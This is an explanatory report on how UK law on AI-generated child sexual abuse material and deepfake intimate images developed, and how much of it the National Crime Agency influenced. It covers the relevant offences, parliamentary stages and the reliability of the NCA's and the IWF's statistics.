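# The UK National Crime Agency and the law on AI-generated abuse material

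## The NCA, the making of law, and what was already illegal

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the United Kingdom's work against serious and organised crime, including online child sexual abuse. That work now covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with artificial intelligence (AI), which ranges from altered photographs of real children to entirely generated scenes. The Online Safety Act 2023 created offences of sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an offence aimed at AI models made to produce abuse images of children, and widened an older offence on "paedophile manuals". The NCA gave ministers and Parliament its view of the threat, but so did charities, police leaders, peers, campaigners and the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, so the documents need to be checked to see how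 much of the new law originated with the agency.

### What the NCA is

Section 1 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* gives the agency two main functions. The first, crime reduction, is to make sure that serious and organised crime is fought effectively, whether by the NCA's own officers or by others. The second is to gather, analyse and pass on intelligence about crime. The NCA can investigate offences and start criminal proceedings in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the section expressly excludes prosecution itself from its crime-reduction function. Nothing in the section gives the agency a part in making law, though its duty to pass on information is broad enough to cover telling a minister about a gap in a statute.

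The agency is a non-ministerial department, which means it has no minister of its own. Under the Home Office's *Revised Framework document for the National Crime Agency* (2015), the Home Secretary appoints the Director General and sets the strategic priorities, while the Director General decides which operations to run and how. The explanatory notes to the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* describe the Director General as operationally independent of ministers, and that independence covers investigations, not policy. A senior Home Office official normally attends the agency's board. The framework document also makes Home Office officials responsible for advising the Director General on the "legislative framework", so on paper, advice about the law goes from the department to the agency. The document does not require the agency to propose new laws.

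The NCA cannot introduce or amend a bill, but it treats pressing for changes in the law as ordinary work. In the National Crime Agency's *Find out more about strategy roles at the NCA*, a member of the Government Relations team describes the team as the main link with the Home Office and says it handles the agency's position with ministers and Parliament. Its secretariat, according to another National Crime Agency page, leads on replies to consultations, parliamentary questions and select committees. Jobsgopublic's *Senior manager national cyber crime unit strategy*, an NCA recruitment notice, lists "informing policy, regulatory and legislative changes" among the tasks of Threat Leadership, the part of the agency that leads the national response to child sexual abuse.

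The NCA does not command the police. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, each under its own chief officer, and the NCA normally works with them by agreement. If agreement fails, the NCA's Director General may direct a chief officer to carry out a task, and must tell the Home Secretary in writing each time. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) represents the forces in Westminster. A police chief's evidence to Parliament is separate from the NCA's, though press reports and debates easily confuse the two.

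CEOP (Child Exploitation and Online Protection) is the NCA's child protection command. Under the framework document, it keeps its own brand and a delegated budget, includes outside partners in its governance and may raise money from donors. The NCA is also the central point to which technology companies and foreign police forces report suspected abuse, as the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation* explains. It therefore sees a great deal of material that no charity or academic could lawfully collect. The agency's close partnerships with charities make influence harder to trace, because they publish together and draw on each other's figures.

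The second is the National Assessments Centre, which turns intelligence into written judgements for use across government. Its best-known product is the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly public account of the threat. The centre also writes intelligence assessments and briefs, mainly for officials.

The agency may not exist in this form for much longer. Its Director General, Graeme Biggar, notes in the foreword to the 2026 assessment that the government has decided to merge the agency with Counter Terrorism Policing into a new National Police Service. A minister told the Lords in January that the change needs legislation and that integration will run into the next Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Police Service Debate* (2026). The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026)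 suggests that the service was still a plan in November.

### How a bill becomes law, and where the agency can enter

Much of the work on a government bill happens out of public view, and officials have usually settled what a clause is for before MPs see it. The department bids for a slot in the legislative programme, as the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) explains in detail. A Cabinet committee has to agree the policy. The official guidance page *Legislative process* describes how policy officials then write instructions for the department's lawyers, who instruct the government's specialist drafters, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel.

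The table shows the Crime and Policing Act's progress through these stages. The Commons dates come from Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the date of Royal Assent comes from the government's document collection, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

| Stage | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Where the NCA's evidence can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work: officials define the problem and the remedy | Before February 2025 | Briefings, intelligence assessments and meetings, all private; replies to consultations and Law Commission reviews, sometimes public |
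| Announcement: ministers say what they intend | February 2025 | Figures and quotations in the government's statement, in public |
| First and second reading: the bill appears, then MPs debate its principle | 25 February and 10 March 2025 | Published assessments that ministers and MPs cite |
| Commons committee: a small group hears witnesses and goes through the clauses | From 27 March 2025 | Oral and written evidence, in public |
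| Report stage and third reading: the whole House can amend, then votes | 17 and 18 June 2025 | Private advice to ministers on amendments |
| House of Lords: peers propose amendments, and the Commons accepts or rejects the changes | Between June 2025 and April 2026 | Private advice to ministers; briefings to peers, which may surface in debate |
| Royal Assent: the bill becomes an Act | 29 April 2026 | None |
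| Commencement: each provision takes legal effect | On the dates set by the Act or by later regulations | Private advice on whether investigators are ready |

Royal Assent and commencement can be months apart, and parts of one section can start on different days. For example, the section that founded the NCA created the agency in law on 27 May 2013 and gave it its functions on 7 October.

The private entries in the right-hand column are hard to check. According to the National Crime Agency's *Governance and transparency* page, Parliament placed the agency outside the Freedom of Information Act for reasons of operational security. Asking the Home Office does not help much, because the Act also exempts information that other public bodies receive from the NCA. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the agency kept quiet, though it cannot be taken as evidence that the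 agency spoke.

Committee evidence shows the process most clearly. On 12 December 2023 Biggar appeared before the MPs examining the Criminal Justice Bill, an earlier measure that lapsed at the 2024 general election. The transcript, TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2023), shows several ways the agency contributes to legislation. Chris Philp, then the policing minister, asked whether the clauses on articles used in serious crime did everything the NCA wanted. Biggar was content with the drafting but pointed out that possessing a childlike sex doll was not an offence. On the confiscation of criminal assets, he said that the agency had "fed a lot into the Law Commission review" and then into the government's consultation. He also asked for penalties for offenders who miss court deadlines in confiscation cases, and Philp promised to look into this immediately.

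Jess Phillips, then an opposition MP, asked what was missing from the bill. Biggar replied that the law had no specific offence for people who moderate or administer websites full of abuse images. The 2026 Act has one. This is consistent with the NCA getting what it asked for, but the Home Office may already have reached the same view, either independently or because the agency had said the same thing earlier in private.

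*Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a Home Office factsheet on the Act's child abuse measures, supports the offence for site moderators with a judgement from the NCA's assessments centre. Its passages on AI models and manuals rely instead on findings by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds and helps remove CSAM online. The factsheet is short and may not reflect everything that officials read, but it does show whose evidence the department chose to present publicly.

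The hearing on the Crime and Policing Bill itself took place on 27 March 2025. The witness table in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2025) lists the NPCC and two other police bodies, and the IWF alongside the charity Action for Children, but not the NCA. The committee also accepted written evidence, so the table shows only who was scheduled to speak that day.

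The NCA can also speak publicly to select committees, which examine a department's work over the long term. Steve Rodhouse, the NCA's Director General for threats, gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee on 20 April 2026 for *The impact of serious organised crime on local neighbourhoods* (2026). Such sessions can influence MPs, but select committees do not amend bills.

### Images of children and images of adults

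English law treats sexual images of children and adults differently. Making, sharing or possessing a sexual image of a child, meaning anyone under 18, is a crime, and whether the child agreed generally makes no difference. By default, adults may make and share sexual images of themselves and of other willing adults, but it is a crime when someone acts without the consent of the person shown.

Someone who uses a nudification tool to turn an ordinary photograph of a 17-year-old into a fake nude has made CSAM and committed an offence, even if nobody else sees the image. If the person pictured is 19, the result is a deepfake intimate image, and whether the user has committed an offence depends on whether that person consented and which acts (making, sharing, threatening to share) Parliament has criminalised.

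The difference also affects where the NCA is likely to be involved. Child protection is one of its stated priorities. On the sexual exploitation of adults, Biggar told the 2023 committee that the agency concentrated on cross-border cases and that the NPCC dealt with those inside the UK. He was not talking about images, but this division of labour is a reason to expect less NCA involvement with adult deepfakes.

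### Why AI-generated CSAM was already illegal

The main statute is the Protection of Children Act 1978. Section 1 makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, to distribute or show one, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. Simple possession is a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, though guides for non-lawyers tend to describe it as part of section 1.

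An **indecent photograph** can be a still, a film, or electronic data that a computer can convert into a photograph. The Act does not define "indecent", so juries apply recognised standards of propriety. An image can be indecent without showing a sexual act.

A **pseudo-photograph** is an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. Parliament added the term in 1994, when the concern was people pasting and retouching pictures on home computers. The test is how the image looks, so prosecutors don't have to prove which software made it or that the child in it exists.

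Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a **prohibited image** of a child. This is a non-photographic image, such as a drawing, cartoon or animation, that is pornographic and is also grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. It must also either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts.

Together, these definitions leave little room for an AI exception. Someone who prompts an image generator for a realistic picture of child abuse makes a pseudo-photograph, possesses it by saving it and distributes it by sending it on. If the picture looks like a cartoon, the 1978 Act does not apply, but section 62 covers anyone who keeps the file, including its maker. The Youth Justice Legal Centre (YJLC), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (“AI-CSAM”)* (2025), advises lawyers that the method of creation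 is irrelevant. It adds that children who make such images of classmates can be prosecuted, although cautions and other alternatives to court are available.

The NCA takes the same view. *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), its guide for schools written with the IWF, tells professionals that CSAM is illegal however it was made, photorealistic or not. This is sound advice for teachers but slightly too broad as a statement of law, because cartoons must still meet the tests in section 62. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, while promoting new offences, also confirms that creating, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images were already crimes.

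The older law left two gaps concerning the means of making AI-generated abuse images, and Parliament addressed both in the 2026 Act. First, an AI model tuned to produce CSAM was not itself illegal to possess or sell, even though its output was. Second, written instructions for generating such images fell outside the "paedophile manuals" offence in section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, because its definition of abusing children sexually left out pseudo-photographs and prohibited images.

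## The NCA's evidence on AI-generated child abuse material

The NCA was warning publicly about AI-generated CSAM by July 2023, about a year and a half before ministers announced the offences on AI models and manuals. Its warnings mostly concerned the images and the harm they do. The published evidence on models and manuals came mainly from the IWF, a charity whose figures the NCA often relied on.

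### Warnings and guidance, 2023 to 2026

Biggar launched the NCA's *National Strategic Assessment 2023 for Serious and Organised Crime* (2023) on 17 July 2023 in *The threat from Serious and Organised Crime in the UK*, his first public speech as Director General. Children & Young People Now's *AI could increase incidents of child sexual abuse* reported him saying that AI would make it harder to identify real children who need protecting and would further normalise abuse. SACPA's *AI could worsen epidemic of child sexual abuse, warns UK crime agency* (2023), a repost of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the stronger claim that viewing abuse images, real or AI-generated, "materially increases the risk" of offenders going on to abuse children themselves. Neither article gives a count of AI images or names a study supporting the claim. The Guardian also reported that instruction manuals were already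 circulating online, but attributed that warning to other experts.

The 2024 assessment gave a new estimate of how many adults pose a sexual risk to children, but the NCA led the launch with drugs, under the title *There has never been a more dangerous time to take drugs*.

AI received closer attention in the NCA's *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025). Analysts judged that most organised offenders had not yet taken up generative AI, but that its use to make CSAM had increased. They described five uses in child abuse:

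- grooming children through invented child personas and cloned voices
- hiding the offender's identity
- extortion with faked nudes
- producing CSAM at scale
- simulating conversations with a child on companion apps, which might encourage risky sexual behaviour

The NCA's analysts had few figures of their own on AI-generated abuse material. They expected that the US clearing house for abuse reports had seen a significant rise in cases involving generative AI during 2024. They also cited the IWF's count of 291,273 webpages, which covers all abuse imagery, not just AI-generated material.

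In June 2025 the NCA and the IWF sent their guide to a network of 38,000 professionals who work with children. The IWF's *Professionals working with children given ‘vital guidance’* (2025) describes an NCA survey from the previous year. Of the education practitioners who responded, 26% did not know that AI-generated CSAM was illegal, and 53% of respondents said that guidance was the resource they needed most urgently. The survey is one of the few pieces of evidence on AI that the agency collected itself. It measured what professionals knew, not how much offending took place, and its respondents may not be typical. Alex Murray, the NCA's director of threat leadership, cited the IWF on the growth of the material.

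The NCA's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) again relied on the IWF, citing 3,440 AI videos that the charity found in 2025. Of these, 65% were in Category A, the most severe legal category. The NCA's analysts also saw signs that AI material was becoming more extreme, but they judged that the overall threat from child sexual abuse had not changed substantially in 2025, after an increase in 2024. In *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026*, Biggar (2026) said of AI only that it "adds complexity and volume". A week later, his colleague Helen Rance went further, saying in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) that AI-generated material "fuels and escalates offending".

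CEOP Education's *Understanding and responding to AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a June 2026 update to the joint guidance, with more advice on prevention covering image consent and the protection of organisations' pictures from manipulation. In July the NCA and the IWF addressed parents directly through guidance on sharing family photographs and through social media adverts.

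### Real victims and real photographs

Investigators study abuse images partly to find the child in them. A realistic fake can lead them to search for a child who does not exist or to dismiss a real victim as synthetic. The agency has made this argument since 2023, and Murray repeated it when the professionals' guide came out. The argument is plausible, but the agency has given no figure to support it, such as the number of investigations that synthetic images delayed. The Home Office writes more cautiously in its factsheet that the extra volume of material "could affect" the identification of real victims.

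There is firmer evidence that offenders use pictures of real children. They can alter an ordinary photograph, or train a model on images of one child and then generate new scenes of that child. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains that real children's faces or bodies may appear in the result or in the training material. Some children have contacted the IWF themselves about faked images, often in connection with sexual extortion. In one case the NCA describes, a gang took pupils' pictures from a UK school's website, made more than 100 sexual images and tried to blackmail the school. These cases don't show how common the practice is, but they do show that synthetic material can have victims, because the child pictured is harmed whatever a viewer does next.

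### Does viewing lead to contact abuse?

The claim that viewing raises the risk of contact abuse is harder to support. The NCA repeated a version of it in February 2026 in *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, where police leads referred to "increasing evidence" of a link between viewing CSAM and contact abuse without naming the research. A link is easier to defend than Biggar's 2023 wording, because two behaviours can occur in the same people without one causing the other.

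*Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (2011), by Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin, pooled earlier studies of men caught for online offences, mostly involving abuse images. About 12% had an official record of contact offending. In the smaller group of studies that asked the men themselves, 55% admitted to it. In studies that followed men for between one and a half and six years, about 2% committed a new contact offence that came to the authorities' attention.

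The self-reports support the agency's concern that someone caught with images may also have abused a child. They do not establish whether the images or the abuse came first, and a man who already abuses children may seek out images for that reason. The low figure at follow-up suggests that most men caught for online offences do not soon go on to contact abuse. However, official records may miss most abuse, and the gap between 12% and 55% supports that possibility. The follow-up studies also covered men who had already been caught, and punishment or supervision may have kept them from contact abuse.

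Offenders also differ from one another. The Australian Parliament's *Offending, prevention and education* reports that witnesses to an Australian inquiry pointed to research suggesting that contact offenders differ from other offenders. Another witness described men who coercively controlled their partners, viewed CSAM and sometimes abused children as well. Online and contact abuse can also overlap. *Child sexual abuse by adults online*, a summary from the Centre of expertise on child sexual abuse (CSA Centre), gives the example of an adult ordering someone else to abuse a child in front of a webcam.

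The 2011 figures predate modern image generators, so they cannot show whether purely synthetic images have the same effect. Such images might arguably divert some people from material made by abusing children. The agency would answer that they normalise abuse, but it has published no study that separates people who view only AI images from everyone else. The evidence supports treating possession of CSAM as a warning sign, but does not establish that viewing AI images "materially increases" the risk of contact abuse.

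### The estimate of up to 840,000 people

The agency's best-known figure in this field is an estimate of the number of adults in the UK who pose "varying degrees" of sexual risk to children. The NCA's *CSA Scale Methodology 2023* (2023) explains the method, which statisticians call mark and recapture. It resembles estimating the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and checking how many of a later catch carry tags.

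The "tagged" group consisted of about 75,000 child sex offenders on the active Sex Offenders Register at the end of March 2020. For the later catch, analysts took adults whom proactive online investigations identified between April 2020 and September 2022. About one in ten was already on the register. If the register holds a tenth of the people caught, it should hold about a tenth of the whole population:

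75,000 ÷ 0.10 = 750,000

The NCA gave a range of 680,000 to 830,000 to allow for sampling error. At one point it describes the 10% as the share of registered offenders whom investigators detected, but the calculation requires the share of detected people who were on the register.

The method also works only if registered and unregistered offenders are about equally likely to turn up in an online investigation, which is doubtful. Police supervise registered offenders, which could make them easier to catch or more careful, and a man on the register for abusing a relative may never have offended online. The agency acknowledges that the result leans towards online offending. It thinks the true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out groups such as offenders abroad and some young offenders. It cannot say how many of these adults are offending at any given time or how dangerous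 each one is.

*Child Sexual Abuse*, a paper from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a survey that also points to a higher number. In a representative sample of 1,473 UK men, 7% reported at least one online sexual behaviour involving children, whereas the NCA's 2023 range equals 1.3% to 1.6% of adults. However, the survey used a broad definition that included flirting online.

The later range, 710,000 to 840,000, comes from the 2024 assessment. Its difference from older figures is not reliable evidence of a surge. The IWF's *Staggering scale of online threat to children revealed* (2021) records an estimate of 300,000 in 2020 and one of 550,000 to 850,000 a year later, but the agency changed its method between the two. The agency also warns against comparing estimates made with the later method, because the samples differ.

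The Home Office's 2026 factsheet attributes to the NCA's assessment a figure of "up-to 840,000 individuals with a sexual interest in children". This omits the lower end of the NCA's range and replaces risk with sexual interest. The NCA's method starts from people caught offending and does not measure attraction. Some people with a sexual interest in children never offend, and some offenders have other motives. For example, the NCA thinks it highly unlikely that sexual interest drives criminals who use intimate images to extort money from children. Christopher Chope's *Chris Seeks Evidence From NCA About Offences against Children* reproduces an earlier written answer in which the department used better wording. In it, the minister Laura Farris referred to adult offenders who pose varying degrees of risk and directed the MP to the published method.

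The National Crime Agency also shortens the figure. In a May 2026 statement, it wrote that up to 840,000 adults, or 1.5% of the population, pose a sexual risk. This version also omits the lower bound but keeps the meaning. Neither form of the estimate measures how many people use AI to make CSAM.

### A thousand arrests a month

Descriptions of the 1,000 arrests a month have also varied. In its February 2026 statement, the NCA reported that it and its policing partners were arresting an average of 1,000 "potential offenders" each month and had safeguarded about 1,200 children. The figure therefore includes arrests by police forces. In March, Rance gave the figure as nearly 1,000 "offenders" a month in relation to online sexual abuse, and the NCA also left out the word "potential" in its May statement.

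According to the February statement, the NCA and police forces across the UK arrested 252 people in one week in January, of whom 118 were charged. That weekly total is consistent with the monthly average, but the agency does not say how many of the arrests involved AI.

### What the IWF found

The IWF's most striking comparison is between 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and about 3,440 in 2025. The choice of videos matters a great deal. Counting images and videos together, the charity found 8,029 realistic AI items in 2025, only 14% more than the year before. That puts the 2024 total at roughly 7,000, nearly all of it still images, so the number of stills must have fallen in 2025 while videos soared. Stills then rose again. The IWF counted 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. (Its totals vary slightly between publications, which makes no difference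 to the trend.)

These figures count what analysts found and assessed. The charity searches for material as well as taking reports, so one newly discovered forum can add a large batch, and searching in different places can change the total. Images that someone generates and keeps on a private device may never be counted. As fakes improve, analysts may also mistake some for photographs. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* cautions against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence.

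Measuring prevalence requires a known population and usually a representative sample. The CSA Centre's *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (2026), for instance, uses the Crime Survey for England and Wales and other research to estimate that at least 500,000 children a year suffer contact abuse in person. The IWF's numbers cannot support a similar estimate for AI-generated material. They are good evidence that many realistic AI videos exist and that offenders adopted the technology quickly, and a legislator may need little more evidence to decide whether to ban the tools.

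### Whose evidence the Home Office used

The Home Office published its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet on 11 May 2026, after the bill became law. The table lists the evidence the factsheet cites for each measure.

| Measure | Main evidence in the factsheet | Named NCA evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make travellers unlock devices at the border | Trials in which officers examined 44 devices with consent and 70% yielded actionable intelligence | The 840,000 estimate; a joint judgement with police that the intelligence was of high value |
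| Offence on AI models made to produce CSAM | IWF counts of AI images and videos; a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims | None |
| Wider offence on paedophile manuals | Guides that the IWF found in March and May 2023; the same IWF counts | None |
| Offence of running or moderating abuse sites | Networking between offenders; IWF counts of abuse reports | A National Assessments Centre judgement that networking underpins most online offending |

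The factsheet attributes that last judgement to the "National Assessment Centre" without mentioning that the centre is part of the NCA. "Almost certain" in the judgement is a standard term in NCA assessments for a probability of at least 95%.

The NCA's public request for a new offence of running child abuse sites is consistent with the evidence it cites. Dodd reported in *Eight in 10 convicted in UK over child abuse images avoid prison* that the agency had called for the offence at a media briefing, the same request that Biggar made to MPs in December 2023. The agency could also draw on its own investigations. Its 2025 assessment describes Colin Thackeray, a senior administrator of a dark-web site who advised other users on grooming children and was sentenced to 17 years.

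The public evidence on AI models and manuals comes from the IWF. Dan Sexton, its chief technology officer, told the bill committee on 27 March 2025 that people could freely share both, according to the IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025). He described 128 models, each trained on a different victim, and the Home Office later used this finding in its factsheet. He also argued that uncertainty about the law led some people to commit acts they might otherwise have avoided. The IWF says it had long campaigned for these measures.

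The NCA is not on the witness list for that hearing, and there is no sign that it gave oral evidence on the bill. Ministers announced the AI offences in February 2025, before Sexton testified, so the testimony cannot have prompted them. The two guides in the factsheet, however, date from well before the announcement.

The National Crime Agency sometimes calls publicly for legislation. In May 2026 it joined police chiefs in asking the government to ban risky platform features for under-16s if companies did not make them safe. Its 2025 and 2026 statements on AI-generated CSAM contain no similar request for offences covering AI models or manuals, which is some reason to doubt that it led the push for them. But the factsheet shows that the Home Office receives NCA judgements outside the published assessments, including the one on the border trials, and the agency may have advised on AI models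 in the same way.

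## Deepfake intimate images and the Online Safety Act 2023

The criminal law on deepfake intimate images of adults developed differently from the law on child abuse material, and the NCA played little part in it. The Ministry of Justice asked for the review that led to the first offences, and most of the public pressure came from academics, MPs and women's charities. The agency's role under the Online Safety Act 2023 concerns child abuse, which many online platforms must now report to it.

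The law of England and Wales has changed how it treats cases like the following. A man uses a nudification tool to turn a colleague's holiday photograph into a realistic naked picture of her, then posts it in a group chat. She is 30 and has not consented to the picture being made or shared.

### How the earlier law left deepfakes out

Before 2024, the main offence of sharing intimate images was in section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, often called the "revenge porn" law. It covered people who disclosed a private sexual photograph or film without consent, intending to distress the person shown. However, section 35 excluded any picture that was private or sexual only because someone had altered it or combined it with another. It also excluded pictures that showed the person in a sexual scene only because of editing, such as a woman's face pasted onto a pornographic still.

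Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 covered a genuine nude photograph with a filter added, because the original was already private and sexual. It did not cover a fake nude made from an ordinary holiday photograph, so a man who shared one of a colleague committed no offence under that section, even if he meant to humiliate her.

Police and prosecutors had only intermittent success using harassment, stalking and malicious communications laws against deepfake intimate images, according to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*. Harassment normally requires a course of conduct, and a single post is unlikely to qualify as one.

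### The section 66B offences

Section 188 of the Online Safety Act 2023 added sections 66B to 66D to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, with effect from 31 January 2024. Section 66B contains four offences.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing without consent (the base offence) | The person shared the image intentionally, without consent and without reasonably believing there was consent | Six months, a fine or both, in a magistrates' court (51 weeks for offences committed after section 281(5) of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 comes into force) |
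| Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | The person shared it intentionally, with that aim and without consent | Two years |
| Sharing for sexual gratification | The person shared it intentionally, for their own or someone else's gratification, without consent and without reasonably believing there was consent | Two years |
| Threatening to share | The person meant the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that the threat would be carried out, or was reckless about this | Two years |

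The sharing offences apply to a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The words "appears to show" reverse the 2015 rule by making the offences depend on what the picture looks like rather than how it was made. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs of people intimate state* advises officers that this wording covers deepfakes.

The man in the example therefore commits the base offence by posting the picture, whatever his motive. If prosecutors can prove that he meant to humiliate his colleague, he faces up to two years in prison, and a mistaken belief that she had agreed is no defence to that charge. If they cannot prove the motive, the court can still convict him of the base offence.

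An intimate state includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. The definition still applies if underwear, or a digital cover of about the same size such as a black bar, hides those body parts.

Exemptions cover pictures of people who were voluntarily naked in public with no reasonable expectation of privacy, and pictures already shared publicly with consent. Narrower exemptions cover ordinary family photographs of children and images shared for a child's medical care. Someone charged with the base offence can avoid conviction by proving they had a reasonable excuse. A company that runs a group chat does not count as having shared a picture posted there.

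When someone is charged with threatening to share an intimate image, prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists. This is useful against deepfakes because anyone with an ordinary photograph and a nudification tool can make such a threat credible.

### Where the offences came from

The Act's intimate image offences largely follow the Law Commission's design. The Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* traces the project to a 2018 study of abusive online communications, which led the Ministry of Justice to request a full review in 2019. *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the summary of the Commission's final report, recommended a base offence that applied regardless of motive, with more serious offences for the two kinds of intent and for threats. It also recommended that the sharing offences cover any image, "original, altered or created in any way".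 More than 300 of the 354 consultation responses supported an offence that did not depend on motive.

The respondents listed in *Appendix 1* to the final report include British Transport Police, North Yorkshire Police, the Crown Prosecution Service, the charity Refuge, the operator of the Revenge Porn Helpline, and the MPs Stella Creasy, Jeff Smith and Maria Miller. The law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley sent a joint response, and their *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse* (2021) supported the proposal that prosecutors should not have to prove harm.

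The list of named respondents does not include the NCA. The agency could be among the 136 who were anonymous, but a national law enforcement body had little obvious reason to hide its name. It more likely did not respond because the review's terms of reference excluded indecent images of children, the part of the subject where the agency leads.

In January 2022 a Commons committee urged the government to include "nudifying" and deepfake pornography in the planned online safety law, according to Police Professional's *Illegal and harmful content could evade new online safety law, warn MPs*. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022) lists McGlynn, Refuge and the End Violence Against Women Coalition among the bill committee's witnesses for 24 May 2022.

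The offences came late in the Bill's passage. In November 2022 the Ministry of Justice (2022) wrote to the Law Commission's chair, promising amendments in the Lords on the sending of intimate images, including the offender's intent and the types of image covered. The government had tabled the amendments by the end of June 2023, when Antoniou (2023) noted their tiered approach in *Online Safety Bill*.

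The NCA's public interventions in these years were about children. In 2020 NCA director Robert Jones appeared before the Home Affairs Committee, where senior NCA and IWF figures warned about Facebook's plans for end-to-end encryption (Guernsey Press, 2020). In March 2022 Jones welcomed the bill's new duty on companies to report child abuse. The public record links the agency to the bill's child abuse duties but not to the section 66B offences. The agency may have advised on those offences in private, but its involvement isn't needed to explain how they got from the Law Commission to the statute book.

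### Creating and requesting a deepfake

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share a deepfake intimate image without consent, but not to make one. The Law Commission had considered recommending an offence of making these images, but decided against it. Consultees said that making them might be common and could cause harm similar to that of other abuse. But the Commission concluded that most of the harm came from sharing the images or threatening to share them.

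Colette Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, found the Law Commission's reasoning inconsistent. The Commission thought that making an image caused too little harm to justify limiting the maker's freedom of expression, yet it recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because whether a type of conduct is harmful enough to be a crime is a separate question from what prosecutors must prove about each victim.

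Allen's comparison with secret photography is stronger. The Commission accepted that someone who secretly photographs a naked woman wrongs her even if she never finds out, because taking the picture violates her privacy and sexual autonomy. It also accepted that making a deepfake violates the sexual autonomy of the woman depicted. The only difference left to justify treating the two acts so differently is that secret photography invades privacy more tangibly. Allen also pointed out that whoever makes a deepfake creates the risk that someone will leak or steal it.

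In 2024 ministers came to support an offence of creating deepfake intimate images and planned to include it in the Criminal Justice Bill, but the bill lapsed. Parliament then passed section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult and a separate offence to request one. Both offences apply only if the adult does not consent and the defendant does not reasonably believe that they do. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought section 138 into force on 6 February 2026.

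Holder, a solicitor at the firm KANGS, explains that the definition covers an image that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, but is not only a photograph or film of that person. It therefore covers the colleague's altered holiday picture but not an unedited photograph.

A person now commits an offence by intentionally creating a deepfake intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the image is never shared. Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent* explains that asking someone else to make such an image is also an offence, whether or not they produce it. If a person is convicted of creating an image, a court can take away the image and the phone or laptop containing it. The creation offence does not cover an image made in January 2026, but posting that image later is a sharing offence.

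The time limits take into account that victims may not discover a fake for months. Prosecutors must bring the case within six months of having sufficient evidence and within three years of the offence. If someone finds a fake four years after it was made, it is too late to prosecute anyone for creating it.

Offenders may also escape punishment because victims do not come forward. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, published by the National Police Chiefs' Council, describes intimate image abuse as vastly under-reported. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser commissioned the research, and the council, not the NCA, publicised it. Refuge welcomed the government's action but called conviction rates for all intimate image offences "woefully low" and asked for better training of police and prosecutors.

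### The ban on nudification tools

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers businesses that supply the tools; the creation offence does not directly address them. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. A separate offence in the same Act covers CSA image-generators.

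The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the developer made or supplied the tool for creating deepfake intimate images. The prosecution does not have to prove what the developer actually intended. An app advertised as a way to undress women in photographs would plainly meet the test. A general-purpose image model that some users misuse is a harder case, because its ability to produce a fake nude does not by itself prove that the developer supplied it for that purpose.

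Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban would apply whether people used a tool for consensual or non-consensual images. The statute is less strict than that suggests, because developers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without consent. A company serving only consenting adults would presumably need a reliable way to check who was in the photographs.

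Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Internet providers that merely carry data are protected, and a host is protected if it did not know what a user had stored and acts promptly when it finds out. Directors and managers can be convicted along with their company if they agreed to the offence or deliberately ignored it. The offence also applies to British people and companies acting abroad, but a foreign developer with no British connection may still be impossible to prosecute in practice.

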